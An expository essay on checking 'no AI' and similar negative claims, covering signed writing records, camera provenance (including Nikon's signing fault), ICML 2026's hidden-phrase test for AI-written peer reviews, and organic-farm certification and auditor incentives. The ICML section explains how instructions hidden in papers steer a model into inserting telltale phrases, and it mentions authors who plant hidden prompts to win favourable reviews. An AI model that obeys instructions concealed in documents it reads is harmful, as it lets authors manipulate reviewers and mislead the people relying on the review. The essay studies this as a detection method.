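A digital signature reveals later changes to a record. The software computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the record, and then signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the record. If the writer later deletes a paste from the record, the check fails.

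That check covers only what the software recorded. Suppose the novelist in the running example gets the plot from a chatbot on a phone, then writes the book in Humanly with its AI turned off. The certificate would correctly show that the writer typed every chapter and never used the built-in AI. Its signature would be valid, but the claim that no AI was used would still be false. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a certificate "cannot prove intention or rule out every outside channel". States' declarations under a treaty can have the same gap, since an accurate list may be incomplete.

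A simple formula separates the two properties:

d = c × r

The detection rate d is c × r, where c is the share of violations that happen where the record can capture them, and r is the share of those that an examiner recognises. Suppose, as before, that 80% of claimants are honest, and that the examiner flags none of them. If c is 0.4 and r is 0.85, d is 0.34, and a clean result raises the probability that a claim is true from 0.80 to 0.86. A signature can raise r by preventing claimants from removing evidence, but even if r reached 1, the probability would be only 0.87. Raising c to 0.9 and leaving r at 0.85 would bring it to 0.94. These rates are invented, but in this example wider coverage raises the probability much more than a perfect signature would.

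### Signed photographs

Photographers have a better chance of a complete record, because a camera captures a picture in a fraction of a second and can sign it immediately. Many manufacturers follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Leica released the first consumer camera with the feature in October 2023.

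The camera attaches a manifest, a set of statements about the picture's origin, along with a hash of the image. According to Nikon's *New Setup Menu Item*, the statements on its cameras can include the camera used, the date and time, and the photographer. The camera signs the manifest with a secret key, and an outside company vouches for that key with a digital certificate.

When the photographer edits the picture in compatible software, the software adds another signed manifest that lists the changes and identifies any that AI made. Other software may add nothing. If someone crops a picture in an incompatible program and then opens it in a compatible one, the next signer implicitly vouches for the crop, according to C2PA. Nikon (2025) warned that even edits made in the camera would carry no provenance information.

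A viewer with the right software can check that the picture and its manifest still match, and that the signer is on a list of trusted signers. The viewer can't learn about steps that nobody recorded. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) makes this point about signed records in general and adds that they cannot establish that a scene is true. A missing manifest reveals little, because the system is voluntary, and screenshots and most uploads remove the manifest.

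The camera's signature also does not establish what was in front of the lens, which could have been a screen. Sony's cameras record extra information so that its Camera Verify service can check for a real, three-dimensional subject. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* cautions that the service verifies how a photo was made, not whether it shows what people claim it shows. The signing licence costs $24.99 a year. Canon (2026) has introduced a newsroom system that keeps provenance records through editing, distribution and publication. Reuters worked with Canon on it before the launch.

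### What happened at Nikon

Nikon introduced signed photographs on its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025, saying that users could prove they had taken a photo with a Nikon. It confirmed a fault in the feature on 4 September and suspended the service the next day. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) quotes a later email in which Nikon told users that it would invalidate the certificates it had issued since the launch, and that the credentials on the affected images "cannot be used as proof of provenance".

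Adam Horshack, the photographer who discovered the fault, showed that a camera could sign an image it had not captured, and later got his camera to sign an AI-generated one. Those records were already false when the camera signed them, and nobody altered them afterward. Nikon's remedy also left honest photographers without proof, because their genuine pictures carried the same certificates.

Revoking a certificate works only if the viewing software checks for revocation. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found that the standard makes this check optional. Months after the revocation, which they date to November 2025, Adobe's viewer still reported the signature on Horshack's AI image as valid. Another viewer marked it invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. Nikon Rumors reported in August 2026, in *Nikon Image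 Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced*, that the service was still disabled.

Golaszewski and colleagues also found that someone could change a picture's timestamp, and on one phone its location, without the viewers they tested detecting the change. Genuine records can also fail the check. An image from an Arizona Secretary of State pilot programme passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. C2PA certifies compatible products largely on the basis of the companies' own reports. The January 2026 version of the standard adopted some of the researchers' suggestions, but the April version addressed none of their concerns. The researchers advise against relying on the system yet for journalism or legal evidence. Their advice is somewhat urgent because governments are writing more rules about provenance, a trend that Abbas, Chesterman and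 Putra (2026), in *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, trace to 2023.

### Supervised production

An invigilator can see things that writing software can't, such as a phone on the candidate's lap. The cost depends on how many people one invigilator can watch and for how long. If an invigilator earns €20 an hour and watches 30 candidates for three hours, supervision costs €2 per script. At the same rate, supervising one novelist for 1,000 hours would cost €20,000.

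A monitored studio makes more sense for short, valuable work, such as a commissioned portrait or a recording session. A witness at a recording session can confirm that a musician played every note, but not who wrote the melody if it was written beforehand.

Filming the room and the screen costs less than a live supervisor, because an examiner can watch a random sample afterwards. If AI use were visible in 1% of the 60,000 minutes in a thousand hours of film, an examiner who watched 299 random minutes, about five hours, would have a 95% chance of seeing it. But if the novelist spent only ten minutes getting a plot from a chatbot, the same sample would have about a 5% chance of including any of that time. Announced visits would reveal even less, since the novelist could wait until the visitor had left to use the chatbot.

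### The burden on honest writers

Most people seem to tolerate recording when they trust whoever will see it. Tran and colleagues surveyed 73 of the 158 students on a programming course that required the recording tool Provena. Only 22% felt pressure from the recording and 14% felt less willing to experiment, while 70% would happily keep using it if it had no bugs. Half worried that it might mistake their normal habits for cheating. One student felt a need to be "right the first time", which is a bad effect for a tool meant to protect practice.

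These responses warrant some caution because fewer than half of the students replied, one of the researchers had designed Provena, and the instructors accused nobody on the basis of its logs that term. Students might feel differently if some of them were accused. Closer monitoring is less popular. Tran and colleagues cite a survey by Balash and colleagues (2021) in which most students who had taken supervised online exams considered tracking of their gaze, mouse movements and browsing unnecessary and distracting.

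A full record, such as Grammarly's, can expose deleted sentences, the names of websites the writer copied text from, and prompts to chatbots. Grammarly lets writers leave the replay out of a shared report, and Sony's customers choose most of what appears in theirs. Leaving material out can protect a novelist's abandoned ideas or a journalist's source, but it also gives the reader less to check. A reasonable compromise would be for a trusted examiner to see the whole record and publish only a conclusion. A label that now relies on the author's word could work this way.

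Disabled writers who dictate, use word prediction or type with a switch are at particular risk of being misjudged because their keystroke logs will look unusual. Zhu and colleagues report no separate error rates for such writers. Dictation software may also count as AI under a broadly worded claim. It is fairest to agree on permitted aids before the work starts and to accept other evidence, such as sound recordings of the dictation.

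The way an institution sets up assignments can also cause false alarms. When Syndergaard and Edwards (2024) let students check their keystroke files for signs of plagiarism, the check flagged nearly every file because the assignments began with code that instructors had given students to paste in. Tran and colleagues recommend treating a flag as the start of a conversation.

### Ranking the records by what they miss

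The table orders the records from those that leave the most unobserved to those that leave the least. It assumes the author used each one throughout the writing.

| Record | What remains unobserved |
|---|---|
| Drafts the author kept | Everything between drafts, and whether the dates are genuine |
| Version history kept by a service | How new text arrived between saved versions |
| Keystroke log with replay | Who composed the typed words, and what the writer did outside the document |
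| Controlled writing environment, such as Humanly | What the writer did on other devices or while away from the page |
| Supervised room | Ideas and memorised text that the writer brought in, and any well-hidden device |

If the camera is trustworthy, a signed photograph is almost as strong as evidence from a supervised room, but only for the moment the picture was taken. If someone then edits the picture in software that keeps no record, the evidence becomes weaker, closer to the methods near the top of the table.

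## How many reviewers kept a promise not to use AI

Scientific reviewers usually work alone on their own computers, so a conference that bans AI has no record of how they wrote their reviews and relies largely on their word. In 2026, reviewers for the machine-learning conference ICML promised not to use AI on about 53,000 reviews, and three checks produced very different results. One test used hidden instructions that lead a model to put chosen phrases in its output, and it flagged about 1.5% of the reviews. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a model. Pangram's detector classed barely half of a sample of reviews as human-written.

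### Two policies and a signed promise

ICML banned reviewers from using language models in 2025. That November, the organisers surveyed past reviewers about what they wanted. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred to be able to use models, though only 74 people responded. The organisers expected some reviewers to break a ban, but thought that violations would not be "rampant".

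ICML 2026 therefore had two policies. The conservative policy banned language models at every stage of reviewing, except for "inadvertent" use through tools such as web search and grammar checkers. ICML thus decided in advance which tools counted as AI. The permissive policy let reviewers use a model to understand a paper, find related work and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

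ICML let authors require the ban for their own papers, but those who did had to accept it themselves if they also reviewed. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng et al., 2026) reports that authors required it for 29.4% of main-track papers. Of the 16,824 reviewers who stated a preference, 16.2% preferred the ban, 33.9% preferred the permissive policy and 49.9% would accept either. ICML then assigned each reviewer one policy for all their papers. About 63% of reviewers were assigned the ban, so most of them had agreed to it without preferring it.

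With each review, the reviewer affirmed that they had "strictly followed" the assigned policy and understood that ICML could reject their own papers if they broke it. Authors who register a book as Human Authored make a similar promise, but the Authors Guild may have to sue to enforce it.

### The hidden-phrase test

The organisers enforced the ban with a method from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) rather than a detector that judges writing style. Such a detector may have a low false positive rate on average but still repeatedly flag an honest reviewer who writes like a model. With the paper's method, organisers check reviews for telltale phrases. If they choose those phrases at random, a reviewer's style has very little influence on the risk of a false accusation.

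For each paper, ICML drew two phrases from a dictionary of about 170,000 and added instructions to the file telling a model to include both in any review. A person reading the paper would not normally see these instructions. A review was suspect only if it contained both phrases. Someone then checked every suspect review by hand, in case the reviewer had noticed the instructions and was just reporting them.

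An honest reviewer could still use both phrases by accident. If a review happens to contain k of the m phrases in the dictionary, the probability that both chosen phrases are among them is

P(accidental match) = k(k − 1) / [m(m − 1)]

If k is 8 and m is 170,000, this is about 1 in 500 million. Across 53,000 such reviews, the chance of any accidental match is about 1 in 10,000. The organisers calculated the same figure for the real reviews, though the eight phrases here are only an illustration. A smaller dictionary makes accidental matches much more likely. In one design Rao and colleagues tried, the hidden instructions asked for one of 1,200 possible opening phrases. An honest review could match with a probability of up to 1 in 1,200, so flagging every match among 53,000 honest reviews could produce as many as 44 false accusations.

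The test misses many violations, however. It works only if a reviewer gives the file to a model, the model follows the instructions, and the phrases remain in the submitted review. In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instructions more than 80% of the time. But Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the test is not difficult to get around and may catch only the most careless use. The test was also public knowledge for almost the whole review period.

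The test still caught 506 reviewers, and ICML deleted their 795 flagged reviews. It also removed 51 of the reviewers from the pool and deleted all their reviews, because the test had flagged more than half of each reviewer's work. ICML requires a nominated "reciprocal" reviewer for each paper, normally one of its authors, and 398 of the flagged reviewers had this role. In the heaviest penalty, the conference rejected their 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. Some of those papers presumably had co-authors who had done nothing wrong.

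The organisers said they were not judging the reviewers' intentions or the quality of the reviews. Some reviewers later wrote to them to admit the violation, which is further evidence that the test was accurate.

### Why the three figures differ

Kim and colleagues ran the survey in July 2026, after the conference had announced its decisions, and tested a sample of the reviews with Pangram. Several of the researchers had also organised the conference, but their results do not reflect well on it. The table shows the results of each measure under the ban.

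| Measure | What it covered | Result | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-phrase test | About 53,000 reviews | 1.5% flagged | Any AI use that left the phrases out of the review |
| Anonymous survey | 732 reviewers | 22.5% reported using a model | Violators who did not answer or did not admit it |
| Pangram | 400 reviews | 52.2% classed as human-written | Light polishing, and help with understanding the paper |

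The hidden-phrase test and Pangram counted reviews, while the survey counted reviewers. The 506 flagged reviewers made up nearly 5% of the roughly 11,000 under the ban, although their flagged reviews were 1.5% of the total. A reviewer who used a chatbot for one review out of five would count as a violator in the survey, but only one of their five reviews would count as a violation in a count of reviews.

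Only about 7% of ICML's reviewers took part in the survey, and people who had broken the rule may have been especially reluctant to do so. Reviewers who had won a top award for their work were overrepresented, though adjusting for this only raised the 22.5% to 23.3%. Some respondents may also have reported tools that the policy allowed, such as a grammar checker. The survey excluded the 506 reviewers the organisers had caught breaking the ban. If the respondents were typical of the reviewers who had not been caught, including those 506 raises the share who broke their promise to about 26%.

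Pangram classed the other 47.8% of its sample as AI-generated or mixed. This is about twice the survey's figure, even though counting reviews instead of reviewers should normally give a lower one. The 47.8% also leaves out many AI-polished reviews. In the experiment by Saha and colleagues, Pangram labelled 74.7% of such reviews "Human", so the 52.2% it classed as human here includes an unknown number of reviews that broke the ban.

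Polishing alone cannot account for the 47.8% if those rates apply here. Even if reviewers had polished every review with a model, Pangram would have labelled only 25.3% of them "AI" or "mixed". Let r be the share of reviews in which a model did more than polish, and suppose that Pangram recognises all of them. The lowest value of r that fits the result comes from assuming that every other review was polished:

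r + 0.253(1 − r) = 0.478

This gives r ≈ 0.30. Allowing for the size of the sample, the minimum could be anywhere from about 22% to 39%.

Those rates may not apply exactly to ICML, whose reviewers may have polished their work more heavily than the experimenters did. The human reviews in the experiment also predated ChatGPT, and Rao and colleagues warn that people's writing may change as they read more text by models. But in tests, Pangram has so rarely flagged unaided English prose that false alarms are unlikely to explain most of the gap. The survey probably understates how many reviewers used AI.

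### What the promise changed

Pangram classed 59% of reviews as human-written among people who had chosen the ban, compared with 29% among those who had chosen the permissive policy. This difference doesn't show whether the promise reduced AI use, because people who prefer a ban probably use less AI anyway.

The researchers therefore randomly assigned reviewers who would accept either policy and whose papers all allowed the permissive one. They put 1,008 under the ban and 912 under the permissive policy. In a sample of 500 reviews from each group, Pangram classed 48.2% as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy. If the reviews are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 7 to 19 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Pangram's errors are also unlikely to explain the difference, since they should affect both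 groups similarly.

The ban therefore changed what reviewers did, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the change came from the promise and how much from fear of the penalty. Some reviewers may have switched from drafting with a model to light polishing, which would still break their promise but would raise the share of reviews that Pangram classed as human-written. Among surveyed reviewers who had not used a model and explained why, 61.7% mentioned complying with the policy.

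The ban had almost no effect on the conference's acceptance rate or review scores. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy, the researchers switched a random 10% to the ban. ICML accepted 27.0% of the switched papers and 26.5% of the others, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a scale from 1 to 6. In 940 papers reviewed by both groups of randomly assigned reviewers, the groups' average scores differed by 0.002. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 5 to 8% longer.

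These results do not rule out that AI influences a reviewer's judgement, because AI use was common under both policies. By Pangram's measure, switching a paper to the ban raised the share of human-written reviews by about 22 percentage points, from 37.0% to 58.8%. If AI use raised a review's score by a full point, the average scores would have differed by about 0.22, which an experiment of this size would have detected. If it raised the score by only a tenth of a point, they would have differed by about 0.02, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

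Authors may also want a ban for reasons unrelated to scores. Some do not want a reviewer to give their unpublished work to a chatbot, and a reviewer who breaks the promise wrongs them even if their paper gets the same score.

### Why reviewers broke the rules

Kim and colleagues asked reviewers who had used models whether any of that use might have been inappropriate. Those who said yes often mentioned too many reviews, too little time and uncertainty about what the rules allowed. One described "the sense of being overwhelmed by review load". The complaint is plausible because submissions to ICML had almost quadrupled since 2023.

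Because the question covered "this or other review cycles" and reviewers under both policies answered it, the answers do not show why people broke this ban. Uncertainty is a better excuse under the permissive policy, where 36.5% of surveyed reviewers reported at least one use the policy explicitly prohibited. A reviewer could easily move from asking a model to explain a proof to asking whether the proof was any good. The conservative policy had far fewer such boundaries, but it required busy people to give up a tool many found useful. Across both policies, 76.3% of reviewers who had used a model said it saved them time.

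### Punishing some reviewers without certifying the rest

The hidden-phrase test provides strong grounds for punishing an individual. At a false positive rate of 0.03%, the upper limit estimated earlier for Pangram on English text, a detector could have wrongly flagged about 16 of the 53,000 reviews if all of them had been honest. The hidden-phrase test had a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging any of them. A flag doesn't show how much of a review the model wrote, but the organisers didn't need to know that under a total ban.

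A clean result is much weaker evidence. The survey excluded the reviewers the organisers had caught, so all its respondents under the ban had passed the test, yet 22.5% of them said they had used a model. If these respondents were typical and told the truth, and ICML had given a no-AI certificate to every reviewer who passed, more than one certificate in five would have been false. Passing the test would have raised the probability that a reviewer had kept the promise only from about 0.74 to 0.775.

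On these figures, the test caught about 18% of the reviewers who broke the ban. If Pangram's count is closer to the truth, the number of reviews the test flagged was only about 3% of the number that contained recognisable AI text. The test also appears to miss much of the AI use under the permissive policy. In the survey, 91.5% of reviewers under that policy reported using a model, but the test flagged only 2.9% of their reviews. ICML took no action against these reviewers because they were allowed to give papers to a model.

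As with false book registrations, a heavy penalty can partly make up for a low detection rate. If a reviewer thinks having their own paper rejected would be as bad as losing 100 hours of work, an 18% chance of rejection is as bad as losing 18 hours, which may be more than a chatbot would save. But the 18% is an average over careless and careful reviewers, and a reviewer who knows how the test works faces a much lower risk. Some survey respondents praised the method but called it "already obsolete" for this reason.

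Others object to the deception. NeurIPS used a similar test in 2026, and one of its reviewers, the computer scientist Sören Auer, wrote that such a trap "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), Auer noticed the hidden instructions and at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted them. His suspicion was reasonable, since authors sometimes hide instructions to get favourable reviews, which ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids. Nihar Shah, who helped develop the test and oversaw its use at ICML, told The Transmitter that researchers had expressed "overwhelming support" for it.

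The test suits the NeurIPS rule better than ICML's total ban, because a hidden phrase in a review is direct evidence that the reviewer uploaded the paper to a chatbot. NeurIPS prohibits such uploads but allows reviewers to use chatbots for background research. Sara Atito, a NeurIPS reviewer, reported finding the same hidden instructions in all four of her assigned papers. If the conference reused the same phrases, honest reviewers who often use them could match on one paper after another. ICML avoided this problem by drawing new phrases at random for each paper. The NeurIPS organisers declined to discuss the details because doing so would make the test less effective.

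## How organic certification checks for forbidden inputs

Organic certifiers visit farms and inspect their records, which ICML had no way to do with its reviewers. An organic label is largely a negative claim that the farmer did not use genetically modified seed, most synthetic pesticides and fertilisers, or certain other inputs. Shoppers cannot check this, so the US Department of Agriculture's rule *National Organic Program (NOP); Strengthening Organic Enforcement* (2023) describes organic foods as credence goods. Certifiers have checked the claim under federal rules since 2002, long enough to show what regular inspection catches and misses.

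### From application to renewal

A farmer in Iowa who wants to sell organic corn must keep prohibited substances off the land for three years before the first organic harvest. The farmer chooses a certifier, which is a private company or government agency accredited by USDA, and pays its fees. There are nearly 80 certifiers, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organic Agriculture Standards* (2025), they had certified 47,566 farms and businesses in the United States and abroad by January 2025.

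The main part of the application is a written plan in which the farmer describes how they will grow the crop, lists every substance they intend to use, and explains how they will keep organic grain apart from any conventional grain. The farmer can check each substance against a national list. Synthetic substances are forbidden unless the list permits them, and natural ones are permitted unless the list forbids them. Copper sulphate, for example, is synthetic but allowed for some purposes, while arsenic is natural but forbidden. Authors who want a no-AI label have no comparably detailed list for software.

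The certifier reviews the plan and sends an inspector at a time of year when the farm's practices can be observed. The inspector must verify, among other things, that the plan accurately describes what the farmer does, according to the 2019 version of the inspection rule reproduced on the website LegalFix. In practice, the inspector walks the fields, looks in the sheds and compares the plan with invoices, field logs and sales records. The farmer must keep those records for five years, and they must show where each product came from, who owned it and how it was transported.

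If the farm follows the rules, the certifier issues a certificate. It has no expiry date, but the farmer must update the plan, pay the fees and pass an inspection every year. A certifier can suspend or revoke the certificate of a farmer who breaks the rules and doesn't correct the violation.

### What changed in 2024

The 2023 rule took full effect on 19 March 2024. It extended certification to many of the brokers, traders and importers who had handled organic goods without oversight, and made several checks compulsory. USDA put the cost at about $19 million a year, or roughly $400 per certified operation.

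Certifiers must now inspect at least 5% of the operations they certify each year without warning, though they may give up to four hours' notice, for example if an inspector needs safe access to part of the site. The visit can cover a single field or set of records. A certifier may not take on a farm that it cannot inspect unannounced. The 5% requirement was not demanding, since 42 of the 49 certifiers that USDA audited in 2018 and 2019 already met it.

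If a certifier chooses farms at random, a farm's chance of at least one unannounced visit in ten years is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, by the sampling formula given earlier. A farmer who cheats for the whole decade will therefore probably avoid such a visit. If only half of these visits would expose the violation, the chance of exposure over the decade drops to about 22%.

Certifiers can improve these odds by choosing farms according to risk. The Texas Department of Agriculture's *Unannounced organic inspections* lists reasons for a visit, including complaints, earlier violations, complex operations, and production of organic and conventional goods that look alike. Suppose a certifier has 1,000 farms and makes 50 unannounced visits a year, 40 of them to the 100 farms it considers riskiest. Each of those farms has a 99% chance of a visit within ten years. The other 900 share the remaining ten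 visits, so their chance is about 11%, down from 40% if all visits were random. This works well if the certifier can tell which farms are risky, but it also helps a cheat with an excellent reputation, so some visits should stay random.

At every annual inspection, certifiers must also trace a product back to the last certified business that held it. USDA's example of organic eggs shows why. The corn in the hens' feed may pass through a grain elevator, a trader, a broker, several warehouses and a barge before it reaches the feed mill, and under the old rules many of the businesses handling it didn't need a certificate.

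Imports now need a certificate from the exporter's certifier stating their origin, type and quantity. In 2017, an investigation found that three shipments of "organic" corn and soybeans, each of at least 36 million pounds, came from uncertified producers in the Black Sea region. By then, buyers had received about 21 million pounds of one shipment, mostly for animal feed. Under the current rule, a certifier would have had to vouch for that quantity before the ship was unloaded, though the certificate's value depends on how well the certifier knows the exporter.

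### Mass balance

A mass balance compares the quantity a business sold with the quantity that its recorded inputs could have produced. Suppose the Iowa farmer has 300 acres of organic corn, and such land normally yields about 3.2 tonnes an acre. The harvest should be about 960 tonnes. The farmer began the year with 40 tonnes in store, ended it with 100 and fed 50 to livestock. The most the farm could have sold is

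40 + 960 − 100 − 50 = 850 tonnes

If the invoices for organic corn add up to 1,250 tonnes, 400 tonnes came from somewhere else.

This calculation combines two checks that USDA keeps separate. A mass balance compares what a farm recorded as harvested or bought with what it sold, used or stored. If the farmer records a harvest of 1,360 tonnes instead of 960, the books still balance. A yield analysis compares the recorded harvest with the acreage, and here it would show 4.5 tonnes an acre, over 40% more than normal, which calls for an explanation. Certifiers must do a mass balance for a selection of products at every annual inspection, but USDA only recommends the yield analysis for most farms. Groups of small producers who share a certificate must reconcile every member's yield with the group's sales, according to the federal regulations (eCFR).

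Yields vary with the weather, so even both checks together leave some room for fraud. If an inspector accepts anything up to 15% above normal, the farmer could pass off 144 tonnes of bought-in conventional corn without raising suspicion. Neither check catches a farmer who uses a forbidden input and sells a normal quantity. Treated seed, for example, is forbidden but doesn't produce a suspicious amount of grain. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Iowa, reports in *Sigourney Man Sentenced to Mail Fraud and Defrauding the IRS* that Mark Haines received 33 months in prison for selling grain as organic after using treated seed.

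When fraud does involve quantity, checks can have large effects. In 2018 and 2019, USDA compared expected and actual yields on farms in the Black Sea region, studied their supply chains and investigated suspect imports. At least 180 operations, 60% of those in the region, lost their certification. The region's share of American imports of organic grain and oilseeds fell from 49% by value in 2016 to 21% in 2018. All of these operations had previously satisfied a certifier, though some may not have committed fraud.

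### Residue tests and the 5% threshold

Certifiers also test soil, water, seeds and crops for forbidden substances. eCFR's *Inspection and testing of agricultural products to be sold or labeled* requires certifiers to take samples each year from at least 5% of the operations they certify and to pay for the tests themselves.

A positive result does not automatically disqualify a crop. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets a tolerance for each pesticide, the largest residue it allows on a given food. Nobody may sell a product as organic if it contains a prohibited substance at more than 5% of that tolerance. If the tolerance for a weedkiller is 10 parts per million, the organic limit is 0.5.

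If wind carries weedkiller from a neighbour's field and leaves 0.2 parts per million on a farmer's corn, the farmer can still sell the corn as organic. If a second farmer sprays the same weedkiller on purpose and rain reduces the residue to 0.2 by harvest, that farmer has broken the rules, even though the corn is chemically identical. Had the drift left 0.8 parts per million, the first farmer could not have sold the corn as organic, despite doing nothing wrong. The label is therefore a claim about what the farmer did, with an added limit on contamination, rather than a guarantee that the food is pure. The same distinction applies in government pest-control programmes, where a farm sprayed under an emergency order keeps its certification but cannot sell the exposed crop as organic.

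For years, many certifiers did little testing. In 2010, USDA's inspector general found that none of the four certifiers it visited ran periodic tests. This led to the 5% minimum, which took effect in 2013. *Residue Testing for a Global Supply Chain* (2025), a discussion paper from the National Organic Standards Board, which advises USDA, reports complaints that the tests rarely find anything. That could mean most farmers are honest, or that certifiers test the wrong farms at the wrong time. Many certifiers choose farms at random, and the paper leans towards requiring them to choose by risk. It also acknowledges that cost affects which farms are tested. One speaker at a board meeting said his certifier had tested only its American clients, although higher travel costs don't make foreign farms less likely to cheat.

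### What enforcement finds

USDA received 732 complaints and inquiries about organic products in 2023 and closed 499 cases, some from earlier years. According to the Congressional Research Service, 60% of the closed cases ended with the business voluntarily complying, 15% went to another body for further investigation, and 14% involved no violation. Of the 327 cases still open at the end of the year, 69% concerned uncertified businesses that called their products organic, and 12%, or about 39 cases, concerned suspected fraud.

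Most of this work is like catching copied Human Authored logos, because anyone can look up whether a business has a certificate. The figures can't show how many certified businesses cheat, because successful fraud leads to no complaints.

The import certificates have begun to help with harder cases. In 2025, irregularities in import data led USDA to two companies that had imported Chinese products without valid certificates and sold them as organic, according to a 2026 enforcement bulletin in the National Organic Program's *Organic Insider*. One imported plant extracts and juices and couldn't verify that they were organic. Its certifier also found violations by the supplier, whose own certifier then suspended it. The other imported frozen vegetables and sent the goods that lacked valid certificates back out of the country. The bulletin doesn't say whether those vegetables were organic.

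In another case that year, raspberries that a Mexican trader had sold to a large American berry brand tested positive for residue of a prohibited substance, and California's organic programme complained to USDA. Investigators traced the residue to a certified grower who had used the same sprayer on non-organic onion fields and hadn't cleaned it properly. The grower gave up certification for the contaminated fields and accepted an extra inspection every year, and 191 cartons of raspberries were destroyed. Nobody had to prove that the grower meant to cheat, because the test had already shown that something was wrong.

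### The Randy Constant fraud

The largest known American organic fraud lasted at least seven years under this system. Randy Constant, a farmer and grain dealer from Chillicothe, Missouri, sold more than 11.5 million bushels of grain between 2010 and 2017, and over 90% of it was falsely labelled organic. *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Iowa, puts the sales at $142.4 million. His 2016 sales amounted to about 7% of the organic corn and 8% of the organic soybeans grown in the country that year. Constant bought conventional grain from other growers and mixed it with organic grain, and he sold crops from certified fields that had been sprayed with forbidden chemicals.

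*Former Kan. ag businessman ran one of the biggest frauds in history* (2020), a Kansas City Star investigation carried by AP, estimates that the grain was worth about half of what customers paid. It found signs that the fraud began in 2006 or 2007. Constant's certifier, Quality Assurance International, approved the business for more than a decade. Maryann Kohl, who inspected it in about 2007 or 2008, already knew Constant but said she had not been lenient. As far as she could tell, he was doing everything right.

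She may have been right about everything she saw. Much of the grain falsely sold as organic grew on other people's land, so a visit to Constant's own fields could not have revealed it. His former business partner, Glen Borgerding, suspected that their company's books had recorded only about a third of what Constant sold as organic in 2006, and that the rest went through a separate firm. If so, the books would have been correct for the sales they included, and a mass balance based on them would have shown no discrepancy.

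A laboratory test exposed Constant once, in 2007, when a Nevada soybean processor learned that a railcar of his "organic" soybeans contained genetically modified ones. One sample tested at 20%, according to *New Yorker magazine article cites The Organic & Non-GMO Report* (Roseboro, 2021). Nevada's state certifier opened an investigation that produced no result, and USDA took no action. AP reports that Constant learned from the incident and never again tried to sell genetically modified grain as organic. He kept cheating, but with conventional grain that no routine test could tell from organic.

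Accounts differ on what ended the fraud. Mark Kastel, co-founder of an organic-industry watchdog, told the public-radio reporter Frank Morris that buyers had discovered genetically modified grain. The federal prosecutor Anthony Morfitt said the case started with a competitor, who noticed that Constant was selling too much grain at too low a price. Morfitt was in a better position to know. The competitor had in effect done a rough mass balance of the market, using prices and volumes that Constant couldn't hide from the people he was undercutting. Federal agents then seized his records and found that he did not have enough organic land to grow what he sold.

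USDA believes the tracing and verification in its 2023 rule would have exposed the scheme earlier. That is plausible, because certifiers must now trace grain back through brokers like the one Constant owned. But detection still depends on someone seeing all the sales, and Constant's certifier had been looking at the same business for years.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Constant hired his own certifier, as every organic farmer does. There is no evidence that the certifier ignored the fraud on purpose, but any certifier that exposes a client loses that client's fees and may frighten off other clients. A field experiment with factories in India measured how much this arrangement can distort an auditor's findings.

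The state of Gujarat requires highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Normally, each plant picks an audit firm and pays it. In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this for 233 of 473 plants, chosen at random (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, pay ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half. The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors, for about 24,000 rupees on average. That was less than an honest audit usually cost, so some auditors probably did not take all the measurements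 they reported.

The colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants that hired their own auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particulates, an air pollutant, but 59% were over it in the repeat readings. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

The table covers all pollutants. The last row assumes that auditors never reported a violation where there was none.

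| Result | Plant hires the auditor | Researchers assign and pay the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to repeat visits | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Share of violations that auditors reported | 35% | 86% |

In the earlier example, where 80% of claimants are honest, a clean report from an auditor who catches 35% of violations raises the probability that a claim is true only to 0.86. With the 86% detection rate, the probability rises to 0.97. The auditors used the same equipment and methods in both groups, and some firms worked in both at once. Those firms also reported more honestly at the plants they had been assigned to, so hiring better people does not alone explain the improvement.

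Plants with assigned auditors also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show whether the random assignment, the central fund, the repeat visits or the higher pay mattered most. They expect the parts to depend on one another. For example, repeat visits give an auditor less reason to be honest if plants can still reward leniency by hiring that auditor again.

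More inspections did not have the same effect. A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), gives preliminary results for plants where the regulator raised its own inspections from two to four a year. Inspectors cited these plants for more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers suggest that there were still too many steps between an inspection and a penalty.

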